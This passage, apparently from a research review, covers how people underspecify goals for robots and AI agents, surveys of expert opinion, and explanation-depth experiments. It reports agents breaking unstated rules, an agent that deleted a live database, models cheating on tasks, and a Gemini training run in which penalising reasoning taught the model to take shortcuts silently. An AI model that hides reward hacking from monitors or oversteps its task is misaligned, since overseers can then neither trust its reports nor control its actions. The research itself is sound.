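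A machine may misinterpret an instruction and do a lot before its owner can correct it. Bridgers and colleagues planned to study whether people spontaneously guard against misreadings when they instruct machines but not when they instruct other people. That would be close to a direct test of foresight. In a simpler experiment, people would write a request, then look for the most annoying way to obey it and do the same for a stranger's request. If they found more loopholes in the stranger's request, they would be able to spot loopholes but fail to apply that skill to their own requests.

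### Instructions for moving things around

In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 750 instructions for physical tasks. Fifty people watched demonstrations of 15 tasks, such as putting objects into bins, and wrote how they would ask another person to do each one. Xu and Wu then compared the instructions with a complete list of the movements each task required.

Every movement has an action, an object and a destination, so a complete command to put a mug, a plate and a cup into a bin has nine parts. "Put the dishes in the bin" covers all nine but states only six, because the listener has to look at the table to see which three objects count as dishes. It also describes three movements as one. "Can you clear the table so I can work here?" leaves the listener to work out nearly everything.

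| Average instruction | Tasks with one movement | Tasks with three or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Share of parts covered in some way | 95% | 74% |
| Share of parts stated outright | 89% | 27% |
| Separate steps mentioned, per movement required | 1.00 | 0.21 |

As the tasks grew, people wrote somewhat more but spelled out much less. They relied on the listener to work out which objects they meant and, above all, what steps to take. They gave a simple rule or purpose when one covered all the movements, and tended to list the movements when they had little in common.

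Xu and Wu then tested three models that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. The models attempted 120 simulated tasks with instructions that left out different details. The strongest model succeeded 38% of the time when the instruction was complete. The table below shows how many percentage points its success rate fell on the same tasks when the researchers changed one feature of the complete instruction.

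| Change to the instruction | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| It describes objects and places in ways that require looking at the scene | 2.8 |
| It gives the result instead of the action ("the banana should be in the bowl") | 4.5 |
| It groups several objects under one verb | 7.6 |
| It describes the objects as a set ("all the yellow objects") | 10.4 |
| It leaves out objects or destinations | 11.1 |
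| It gives only a purpose ("I want the objects sorted by color") | 15.2 |

The models did fairly well when they only had to look around, but much worse when they had to work out the steps. As tasks get longer, people leave out more of the steps, which is information these models are bad at supplying.

That doesn't show that the fifty people misjudged anything. They were writing to a human, who would have had no trouble with "clear the table". Nobody asked them what they would have written for a robot or whether they expected one to succeed. The robots never received their sentences, only variants that a language model had generated. The robots also failed at least 62% of the tasks when the instructions were complete, so much of the difficulty lay in the robots. On longer tasks with complete instructions, one robot's success rate rose from 8.2% to 19.5% when it received the same steps one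 at a time.

### When the job looks finished

When a robot grabs the wrong cup, its owner can notice the mistake. Software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer, are more capable, but their failures can be harder to see. Researchers dispute whether language models have made goals easy to specify, but one test shows what can happen when a software agent completes a task without knowing the rules.

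In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote one complete and six incomplete instructions for each of 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting folder permissions. In the incomplete ones, the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (what it needs to know to produce it) or the constraints (rules about what it may do along the way) were ambiguous or missing. The researchers tested five models, each with four kinds of software for running agents, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored whether each run completed the task and whether it followed every rule in the complete instruction, including any the agent hadn't seen.

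| Problem with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Finished tasks that broke a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 1% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 3% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 9% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 9% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 8% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 53% |
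| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 100% |

On average across the last two rows, unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 percentage points but compliance by 73. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every run they finished, and the few runs that kept the rules were unfinished. This was true of every combination of model and software, so choosing a better model from the five wouldn't have helped.

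Someone who judges her instructions by whether the job gets done will usually find out if she forgets to state a goal, because the agent stops short or produces the wrong thing. If she forgets a constraint, she sees the same completion rate as if she had written everything perfectly. In the folder permissions task, for example, an agent fails on compliance if it opens a forbidden credentials file, even if the final permissions are right. She would have to read a log of its actions to discover this, and she probably won't if the folders work. After a hundred such jobs, she would have good evidence that she states goals well but none about how well she states constraints, so she might become more confident in her instructions even though they were just as incomplete.

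It is unfair to grade an agent on a rule that nobody told it, but the goal was still underspecified if its author wanted the rule kept. A more serious reservation is that the compliance rate of 4.7% depends heavily on the design of the test, because the researchers built tempting ways to break the rules into the tasks, such as tools that gave access to protected information. An agent might never touch a forbidden tool in an office where the tool is useless for the job. Agents could also avoid breaking unstated rules by asking clarifying questions, but they seldom asked when constraints were unclear.

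Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied 69 tasks where a mistake can do real damage. The tasks come from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, and include deleting old branches of code and undoing a release. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which differ in how clearly they identify the action and its target and in how far a mistake would spread. The researchers tested five combinations of model and agent software without requiring human approval for each action.

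When the agents acted, they changed something they shouldn't have or did more than the task required in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the combination. When runs in which they didn't act are included, the range is 27% to 46%. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. Among runs with an action, 67.9% were safe and correct when the instruction named the target uniquely, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase that fitted several things, like "the old one". Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of safe and correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%.

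These agents were hardly more careful when more was at stake. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread to shared or live systems.

Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a company's test system reportedly deleted the company's live database and backups. A loss like that is soon noticed. When someone writes "the old one" with a single configuration file in mind, but three are old, the agent may delete the wrong one. That mistake is harder to notice, and the agent may report success whichever file it deletes.

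The results for vague targets are less damning than they look, because a human engineer given the same phrase couldn't have known which file to delete either, though she would probably have asked. Three of the five combinations asked fairly often, and the one that acted most almost never asked. Several of the models were also small or already dated by 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best agents. But vague targets should still lead to wrong ones with better models, because even a skilled agent can't tell from a vague phrase which of three files a stranger had in mind.

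The tests of robots, office tasks and DevOps all use instructions that researchers or language models made incomplete on purpose. They measure how much an omission hurts performance, but not how often people leave things out. They also don't measure people's confidence in their own instructions, because no one who wanted the job done wrote them.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. They began by collecting two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent, and picked out the cases in which a researcher read an answer and then rephrased the question. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The added information was most often a limit on scope, such as a period or a place (45% of the 176), followed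 by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three research agents. When the scope or the technical terms were missing, the answers generally covered significantly less of what the complete question required. Removing preferences had less effect. Citation accuracy, which the researchers could check for two of the agents, didn't change significantly. Someone who asked about home delivery of HIV drugs and forgot to say that she meant during the pandemic could therefore get a report on a broader question and find, if she checked its references, that they supported what it said.

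The agents seldom warned their users. Most often they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption had lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed, perhaps because agents notice only the worst gaps. An assumption stated at the top of a long report still helps a reader who sees it, because she then knows what to correct.

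The 176 questions come closer than anything else here to showing people discovering omissions in their own requests, but they don't prove an illusion. The three researchers may have known that their first question was rough and sent it anyway, since a second attempt takes little effort. They may also have learned from the first answer what they wanted to ask, much as Simon's architect remembers the heating only when he gets to it. These possibilities would have been easier to tell apart if the researchers had predicted before each search how useful the answer would be. Predictions couldn't correct for the sample, however, which contains only conversations in which a researcher saw that the answer wasn't what she needed. Anyone who accepted a well-cited answer to the wrong question had no reason to write again, so her question isn't among the 203.

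## Whether people underestimate or overestimate the difficulty

None of the people who wrote reward functions or instructions in these studies said beforehand how hard they expected it to be. Survey researchers have asked about difficulty more directly, but their respondents are mostly specialists, and the questions concern goals for machines far more capable than a robot vacuum cleaner.

### What AI researchers answer

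AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on two rounds, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and compares them with a round from 2016. One set of questions opens with a summary of Stuart Russell's warning that with highly advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents say whether this problem is important and how valuable it is to work on it today, and they answer the question "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?"

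In 2023, 36% of researchers rated the problem "harder" than other problems and 21% rated it "much harder", while the remaining 43% thought it was about as hard or easier. That year, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. The answers in 2022 were similar, and in both years researchers rated the problem as harder than they had in 2016.

Most AI researchers don't think the problem is easy, but nobody can say whether they are right, because the scale has no units and compares the problem only with other problems in AI, which keep changing. The 2023 round took place in October, almost a year after ChatGPT launched. If chatbots had made translating or summarising look easy, respondents could have rated Russell's problem as harder relative to other problems without changing their minds about it.

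It is also unclear which problem the respondents had in mind. Russell's phrase is about asking for the wrong thing, but *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the same survey, puts it under the heading "The alignment problem", a term that usually covers much more. Someone could answer "harder" because they think goals are hard to state or because they think goals are hard to train into a machine, even if they think the other step is easy.

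Wording can matter a lot in these surveys. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. They report only one wording of the difficulty question, which respondents saw right after an argument that the problem is real. Each respondent also saw only some of the survey's questions, so the difficulty question probably had far fewer than 2,778 answers.

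Critics have focused on who responds to the survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part, compared with 4% for another large survey of researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculates that the respondents are more junior and more eager to be heard. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which answers part of the criticism, but people who already found the problem hard may still have been more willing to spend time on a survey about it.

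Several other questions in the survey are about danger, which is easy to confuse with difficulty. In one, respondents say how much concern is warranted about a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are "not set right". Grace and colleagues point out that people may call this scenario concerning because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible. People can think either without having a view about how hard it is to set goals right.

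Surveys of other experts also measure views about how AI will turn out, rather than about how hard it is to specify its goals. In one from 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. In another from 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would end up. A professor might be optimistic because she thinks the problem is easy, or because she thinks it is hard but expects her colleagues to solve it.

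Polls of the public or of officials would also have to separate worry about AI from opinions on how hard it is to tell a machine what to do, because a voter can worry about AI without having any opinion on that difficulty. They would need different wording too, since "compared to other problems in AI" means little to a nurse or a member of parliament. In 2023, 55% of the AI researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. That is a guess about other people, and it concerns risk rather than the difficulty of specifying goals.

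### Experts who don't know the terms

A researcher's opinion about difficulty is presumably worth more if she knows the problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how well they knew various concepts. About 10% of the people he e-mailed took part.

| Concept | Know it well or fairly well | Have never or only heard of it |
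| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (pursuing what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

The paper's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but according to its results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The least familiar concept is the most closely related to stating goals, since it is a proposal for what the goal should be.

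People can know a problem without knowing its name. Few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. A robotics engineer may have spent years closing loopholes in reward functions without reading anything about alignment.

Experts who knew the concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may come first. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme. Probably only seven safety researchers answered, since their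 average answers to all nine of his statements about AI are multiples of one seventh.

Field also ran a small experiment that bears on whether unfamiliarity causes the scepticism or results from it. He gave each participant one of four texts at random, including an excerpt by Russell on alignment risks and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention them. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is slight evidence that unfamiliarity doesn't cause the scepticism, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

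None of the survey's nine statements was about how hard it is to specify goals. The survey shows that many experts haven't studied the problem, but not whether they underestimate its difficulty. The undergraduates who rated physics problems sometimes judged them by how unfamiliar the problems were, so ignorance could even make goals look harder to specify.

### The case that specialists overestimated it

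Some specialists may have overestimated the difficulty. The evidence concerns a few theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the risks of advanced AI long before ChatGPT appeared. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who wishes for her to be farther from its centre. The wish comes true when she is thrown out of the building, but the wisher also wanted her alive and unhurt. A wish that listed every such condition would be very long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made similar points about programming human values in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

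Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thinks these theorists should have become more optimistic when they saw GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model. He focuses on what MIRI called the value identification problem, which he describes as producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. People have to be able to consult this function. An AI that merely understands human values isn't enough, because it might lie about them or stay silent.

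Barnett claims that MIRI expected two hard problems, writing a function that judges whether outcomes are good or bad and getting a machine to pursue it, and that the first has turned out easier than MIRI expected. In his view, GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function. It generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what he intended rather than what he had literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor to judge outcomes and use its answers as the function. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI ever thought AI would fail to understand them.

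His best evidence is a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. That is a failure to state the goal, and Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

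Barnett suspects that the theorists misjudged the order of events. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". By 2023, GPT-4 could understand most English sentences but did not control Earth's destiny. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good at language so early.

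How hard it is to specify a goal depends on what the machine can understand. Someone who expects computers to understand English only when they are about to overtake humanity will conclude that people have to write goals in code or numbers. Goals are hard to write in that form, as the failures of trained people on a small grid show. So the theorists may have been right about the difficulty of writing goals in code, but they were wrong about when people would be able to use words instead.

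### What the theorists reply

In Barnett's own summary, they reply that they never argued an AI would fail to understand human values, only that it would be hard to make it care about those values. Soares has written that most of the alignment problem lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than in choosing what to point it at.

A technical agenda that MIRI published in 2017 supports this reply. It compares an AI's relation to its designers with people's relation to natural selection. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. A machine could likewise work out what its designers intended without having any motive to do it, so designers must also build it to pursue those intentions. The agenda cites Bostrom's book for this point. The same passage also says that writing out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable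 form is implausible "even for simple tasks". MIRI evidently worried about both problems, as Barnett says, although he chose the quotations and the theorists may have weighted the two problems differently.

An obvious way round the first problem, telling the machine to work out what people mean and then do that, still leaves the designer with a specification problem. Bensinger rejected this approach in an essay because someone has to program that instruction too, and there is "no ghost in the machine" to interpret it. Instead of defining a clean room, the designer has to define what it is to mean something, and whose meaning counts if the parents and the toddler disagree about the room.

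Bensinger was warning against Pea's "superbug", the belief that there is a hidden mind inside the computer. His objection is weaker for language models, which often interpret instructions sensibly, but it still applies. The developer still has to train the model to act on its interpretation, using scores, examples or written principles that may be wrong. A user who types "clear the table" may have an easier job than Mickey Mouse had, partly because the people who trained the model do the harder part.

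Another reply is that exactness matters more as machines become more powerful. Suppose a model scores 1,000 possible plans and gets 999 right, but gives its highest score to a terrible one. A person who picks at random from the plans it approves will rarely pick the terrible one, but a machine that searches for the highest score will pick it every time. A model accurate enough to give advice could therefore be a bad goal for another machine to pursue.

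Barnett anticipates the demand for a higher standard and thinks it unfair. He reads Yudkowsky's essay as requiring only the judgements that the wisher would make, which are already in the wisher's head, and not those of an ideal being. This reading seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection about search, because a machine could also find plans that an ordinary person would misjudge. Barnett concludes only that very naive approaches, such as writing out human values by hand, won't work, and that the complexity of values is otherwise weak evidence about whether alignment is hard.

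### Stating, understanding and adopting

Much of this disagreement is about which task people mean when they call goals hard to specify. A person has to state the goal, the model has to understand what the person wants, and the model's behaviour then has to aim at that goal. Each of these can fail, even in everyday situations.

| Task | How it can fail | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
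| Stating the goal | Nobody mentions the nut-free portion | Studies of people writing reward functions and instructions |
| Understanding it | The robot takes the homework for rubbish | Tests of how models handle missing or misleading information |
| Adopting it | The robot can tell where the dishes belong but hides them under the table, because training rewarded an empty table | Studies of cheating and shortcuts by trained models |

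Barnett's examples are mainly about understanding. They also show some adoption, because GPT-4 acted on what he meant rather than just describing it, but only in ordinary conversations. MIRI's reply is about adoption in far more capable machines, and good behaviour in conversations is weak evidence of how those would behave. Neither side offers evidence that people have become better at stating goals.

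People may not need to specify their goals completely for a model to achieve them. Suppose a person states a fraction *s* of her requests completely, the model correctly fills the gaps in a fraction *u* of the rest, and it pursues the goal it has understood in a fraction *a* of all cases. Her requests then succeed at a rate of (*s* + (1 − *s*)*u*)*a*. If *s* is 50% and *a* is 95%, she succeeds 47.5% of the time with a model that fills no gaps and about 90% of the time with one that correctly fills the gaps in 90% of her incomplete requests. She could easily attribute the improvement to her own skill, although she still leaves something out of half her requests.

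The debate about adoption also matters because, under the formula, her success rate can't exceed *a*, even if she states everything perfectly or the model understands everything. The figures are invented, and a single value of *u* is a simplification because models fill gaps about format much better than gaps about rare conditions, and agents given incomplete instructions still break rules that nobody mentioned.

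Understanding can also fail when a user says too much. In a Google DeepMind test described in EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026), researchers added plausible but wrong suggestions about method to a set of tasks for AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only some of the loss. The model could evidently do many of these tasks without the suggestions, so the problem was how it treated them. It may have treated the suggested method as part of the user's goal, or simply as good advice. A human assistant might do either, but a user who expects the model to follow her aim rather than her words would be too confident.

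### A penalty that reached the wrong text

In 2026, professional developers at Google trained a model on a goal they hadn't intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Penalising a model for what it writes there may teach it to write something else while it behaves as before. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

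The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any model Google released.

| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

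A rough calculation suggests that the model took more shortcuts by the end, although the word count alone would have made the penalty seem to work. If the features in the second row track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it took silently rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. That 10% fall is much smaller than the 61% fall in words, so the model presumably still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer words.

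Google also analysed a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned a high score.

The developers wanted the model to stop taking shortcuts, but part of what they penalised was writing about them. The stated goal was therefore wrong, but apparently by accident, and such a mistake doesn't require an illusion of understanding. The model's understanding wasn't the obstacle either, since it had been able to describe its shortcuts. It adopted something closer to the penalty than to the purpose behind it. Barnett's critics would expect this, though a small run with a faulty penalty can't show how often it happens when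 the penalty is correct.

Newer models may be better at adopting their users' goals. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the report is right, *a* is rising. Google's figures are a reason to check that any improvement appears in the models' work as well as in what they write about it.

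### Whose estimates can be checked

The people AI Impacts surveyed estimated the difficulty, but no particular date would settle whether a judgment like "harder than other problems in AI" is right. They also predicted when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, and those predictions can be checked over time. But a researcher who predicts those dates well may still be a poor judge of how hard alignment is.

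One relevant forecast from the theorists at MIRI can now be judged. It concerned how early machines would master language, and it was too pessimistic. Their central claim is about machines more capable than people, so nobody can check it until such machines exist, and Yudkowsky thinks it would then be too late to learn from the result. Barnett's forecasts are easier to check because they concern the near future and ordinary tasks. He also offered to bet on whether AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones as reliably as people do, once both sides agreed on how to measure it.

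In Google's case, by contrast, the outcome is known to a tenth of a percentage point, but there is no public record of how confident the engineers were beforehand that the penalty would apply only where they intended.

People's estimates of the difficulty would be easiest to check when their goals are modest. Someone who asks a robot to clear the table, or an AI agent to sort her files, can predict how often it will do what she wants and then count the successes within a week.

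## Asking people to explain as a correction

Psychologists use explanation tasks to detect the illusion of understanding, but the same tasks might also correct it. Asking someone to explain how a policy would work takes a few minutes, and nobody has to mark the answer. But the exercise helps little if people rate their understanding lower and then make the same decisions they would have made anyway.

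### Political opinions

The best-known test is *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), by Philip Fernbach and three colleagues. They asked 198 Americans to rate their understanding of six policies from 1 to 7, including a flat tax, a carbon trading scheme and sanctions on Iran. Participants then explained two of the policies step by step and rated those two again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

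Fernbach and colleagues also measured how extreme people's positions were, using the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most extreme). Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28, equivalent to 13 in every 100 people moving one step towards the middle while the rest stayed put. Some of them may have moderated their answers only because it seemed proper after writing a poor explanation. To guard against this, the other 111 participants gave their positions only after explaining, and they averaged 1.19.

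In the second experiment, 47 people explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their own positions. A reason can appeal to a value or a rule, so people can give one without knowing how the policy works. Ratings of their own understanding fell more among those who explained, and only they became more moderate. The paper reports the difference in moderation between the groups as significant at the 5% level, but the reported test statistic (*F* = 3.90, with 1 and 110 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.051. A result this close to 0.05 is not strong evidence, whichever side it falls on.

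In the third experiment, 92 people either explained a policy or listed reasons, then received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep, refuse or donate to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people who began with the strongest views, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons. Among people with the weakest views, the choice of task made no detectable difference.

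Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the effect on opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Participants again lowered their ratings of their own understanding, but their positions did not become more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that those who put their understanding of a policy into words held more extreme positions, the opposite of the original result.

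The philosopher Neil Levy reads the record more favourably. In *Too humble for words* (Levy, 2023), he cites three successful replications and concludes that explaining does often reduce support for policies. One of the three is Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo's *I Know That I Know Nothing*, which tested whether the task reduces prejudice against people with different views. Its first experiment, with 296 people, found no evidence that it does. The Hong Kong results, which appeared after Levy wrote, make his conclusion harder to defend.

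The fall in self-ratings is much better established, although it may not be specific to explaining. A master's thesis, *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021), reports two more replications, with 241 and 250 people, that compared explaining with listing reasons. Explaining didn't lower self-ratings more than listing reasons did, although Yılmaz had expected it to, at least on issues that people don't regard as moral.

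### Issues on which people might move

In 2022, Steven Sloman, one of the original researchers, and Marc-Lluis Vives proposed a reason for the failures. They think trying to explain a policy can moderate someone's view of it only if she supports it for its consequences. If her support expresses a value that she won't trade against anything else, learning that she can't explain how the policy works is irrelevant to that support.

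Levy describes a study that tested this with four American issues. The researchers expected people to judge two of them, cancelling student debt and capping prescription medicine prices, by their consequences. They expected the other two, background checks for gun buyers and stricter conditions for citizenship, to involve protected values. Explaining the issues lowered people's ratings of their understanding of all four, but it moderated their positions only on debt and medicines.

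This doesn't yet explain why Crawford and Ruscio found no effect, since they used the same policies as the original study. Sloman and Vives point to the eight years between the two studies. A policy that people once judged by its consequences can become a sign of party membership, and Sloman and Vives suggest that this happened to carbon trading and the other policies.

That explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. There were also only two issues of each kind, so some other difference between them could have produced the result. Yılmaz's thesis also separated moral from non-moral issues, based on a pilot study, and explaining didn't moderate views more on the non-moral ones. A fair test would take several new policies, predict in advance on which ones explaining will moderate people's views, and repeat the experiment a few years later to see whether the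 effect has faded.

### Giving more weight to economists

A person who discovers a gap in her knowledge might keep her opinion but listen more carefully to people who know more. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Ethan Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) tested this with economic questions before their experiments on unrelated topics. They asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off". Participants then saw how 100 people had answered and gave their own opinion again. The figures came from a panel of economists, but half the participants were told the figures came from the general public.

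The table shows how far people moved towards the majority, on a scale from 1 to 5. Studies 1 to 3 are about trade with China, and the last two combine five economic issues. The table omits a question about the gold standard from Study 1.

| Study | What people wrote first | Shift towards economists | Shift towards the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 2 | How trade with China affects the economy | 0.33 | 0.11 |
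| 3 | The same | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 3 | How a city recycles | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 4 | How the economic issue works | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 4 | Why they held their opinion | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 4 | How a helicopter takes off | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 5 | How the economic issue works | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 5 | A copy of someone else's text | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In Study 1, people did not give economists significantly more weight than the public. In the next three studies they did, regardless of the topic they had written about. Meyers and colleagues think that failing to explain one topic makes people feel ignorant in general, which would fit their later finding that people also lowered their self-ratings on unrelated topics.

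Only Study 5 had a proper comparison group, and it doesn't support the claim that explaining an issue makes people listen to experts. People who had copied out a passage gave economists almost as much extra weight as people who had explained an issue did, and the difference was not significant. When the researchers pooled all five studies, explaining did seem to help, but much of the comparison group came from Study 1, whose participants wrote nothing and were recruited separately. In the last two studies combined, the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.52), so the claim is promising at best.

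In Study 5, 403 people finished in the copying group but only 246 in the explaining group. The researchers suspect that many people quit when they saw that they had to write an explanation. In Study 4, coders who didn't know the hypothesis read the responses. By one coder's count, 48% of those asked how an issue works actually explained how, and 38% argued for their opinion instead. The figures for people asked to give their reasons were nearly the same. The second coder put even fewer responses in the "how" category, and the two coders agreed only moderately. If people asked to explain a policy often argue for their opinion instead, that could be one reason the effect on opinions is so unreliable.

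### A week later

Most of these experiments end within minutes of the explanation, but the second experiment in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, a thesis by Julianne Wilson at Lehigh University, included a follow-up 7 to 10 days later. The 133 students rated how well they understood 12 household devices, explained six of them, and came back to rate their understanding again.

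Their ratings had recovered slightly but were still clearly below the original level. The recovery was statistically significant in one version of her model (*p* = 0.010) but not in the other (*p* = 0.067). At the start of the second session, students gave similar ratings to devices they had explained before (3.13), devices they had only rated (3.04) and devices that were new to the study (2.91). Wilson concludes that the doubt had spread to new devices. It may have, but no group skipped the explanations in the first session, so students may just have understood the new devices less well.

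In the meantime, 22 of the students had looked up at least one device. Wilson excluded those ratings because she was studying memory for the earlier doubt. For a policymaker, the lookups may be the most encouraging part of the thesis, since a person who finds that she can't explain something and then looks it up has corrected her understanding as well as her self-rating. Unfortunately, nobody measured how many students would have looked up a device anyway, so it is unclear how many did so because they had been asked to explain it.

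### Explanations from a chatbot

Looking something up may also bring the illusion back. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025), 102 university students had to explain four things, such as how zippers work. One group first asked a customised version of ChatGPT, which replied with explanations prepared in advance. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third got no help. Students used a 7-point scale to predict how good an explanation they could give, then wrote the explanation and rated it.

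Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among students who had read the same text and 0.90 more than among those without help. Since the information was identical, asking a chatbot for it seems to have made students overestimate what they could do. According to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same study, the chatbot group's explanations were also less accurate than the readers'. The students may have read less carefully when the text came as an answer to their own question. The groups were small, and the 0.54-point difference has a margin of error of about half a point, so it could be close to zero or as large as one point.

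These students used the chatbot before explaining, and writing the explanation still lowered their ratings, so a chatbot doesn't make the correction useless. But someone who has just failed to explain an AI rule might then ask a chatbot, read a fluent answer and feel that she now understands the rule. No one seems to have measured whether confidence rises more than knowledge in that case.

In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked 80 students to explain step by step how ChatGPT produces its answers, including how it selects and verifies information. Another 90 students instead read a university's warning against submitting AI-generated text. Explaining lowered students' ratings of their understanding, but it didn't change how likely they were to submit text from ChatGPT or how wrong they thought that was.

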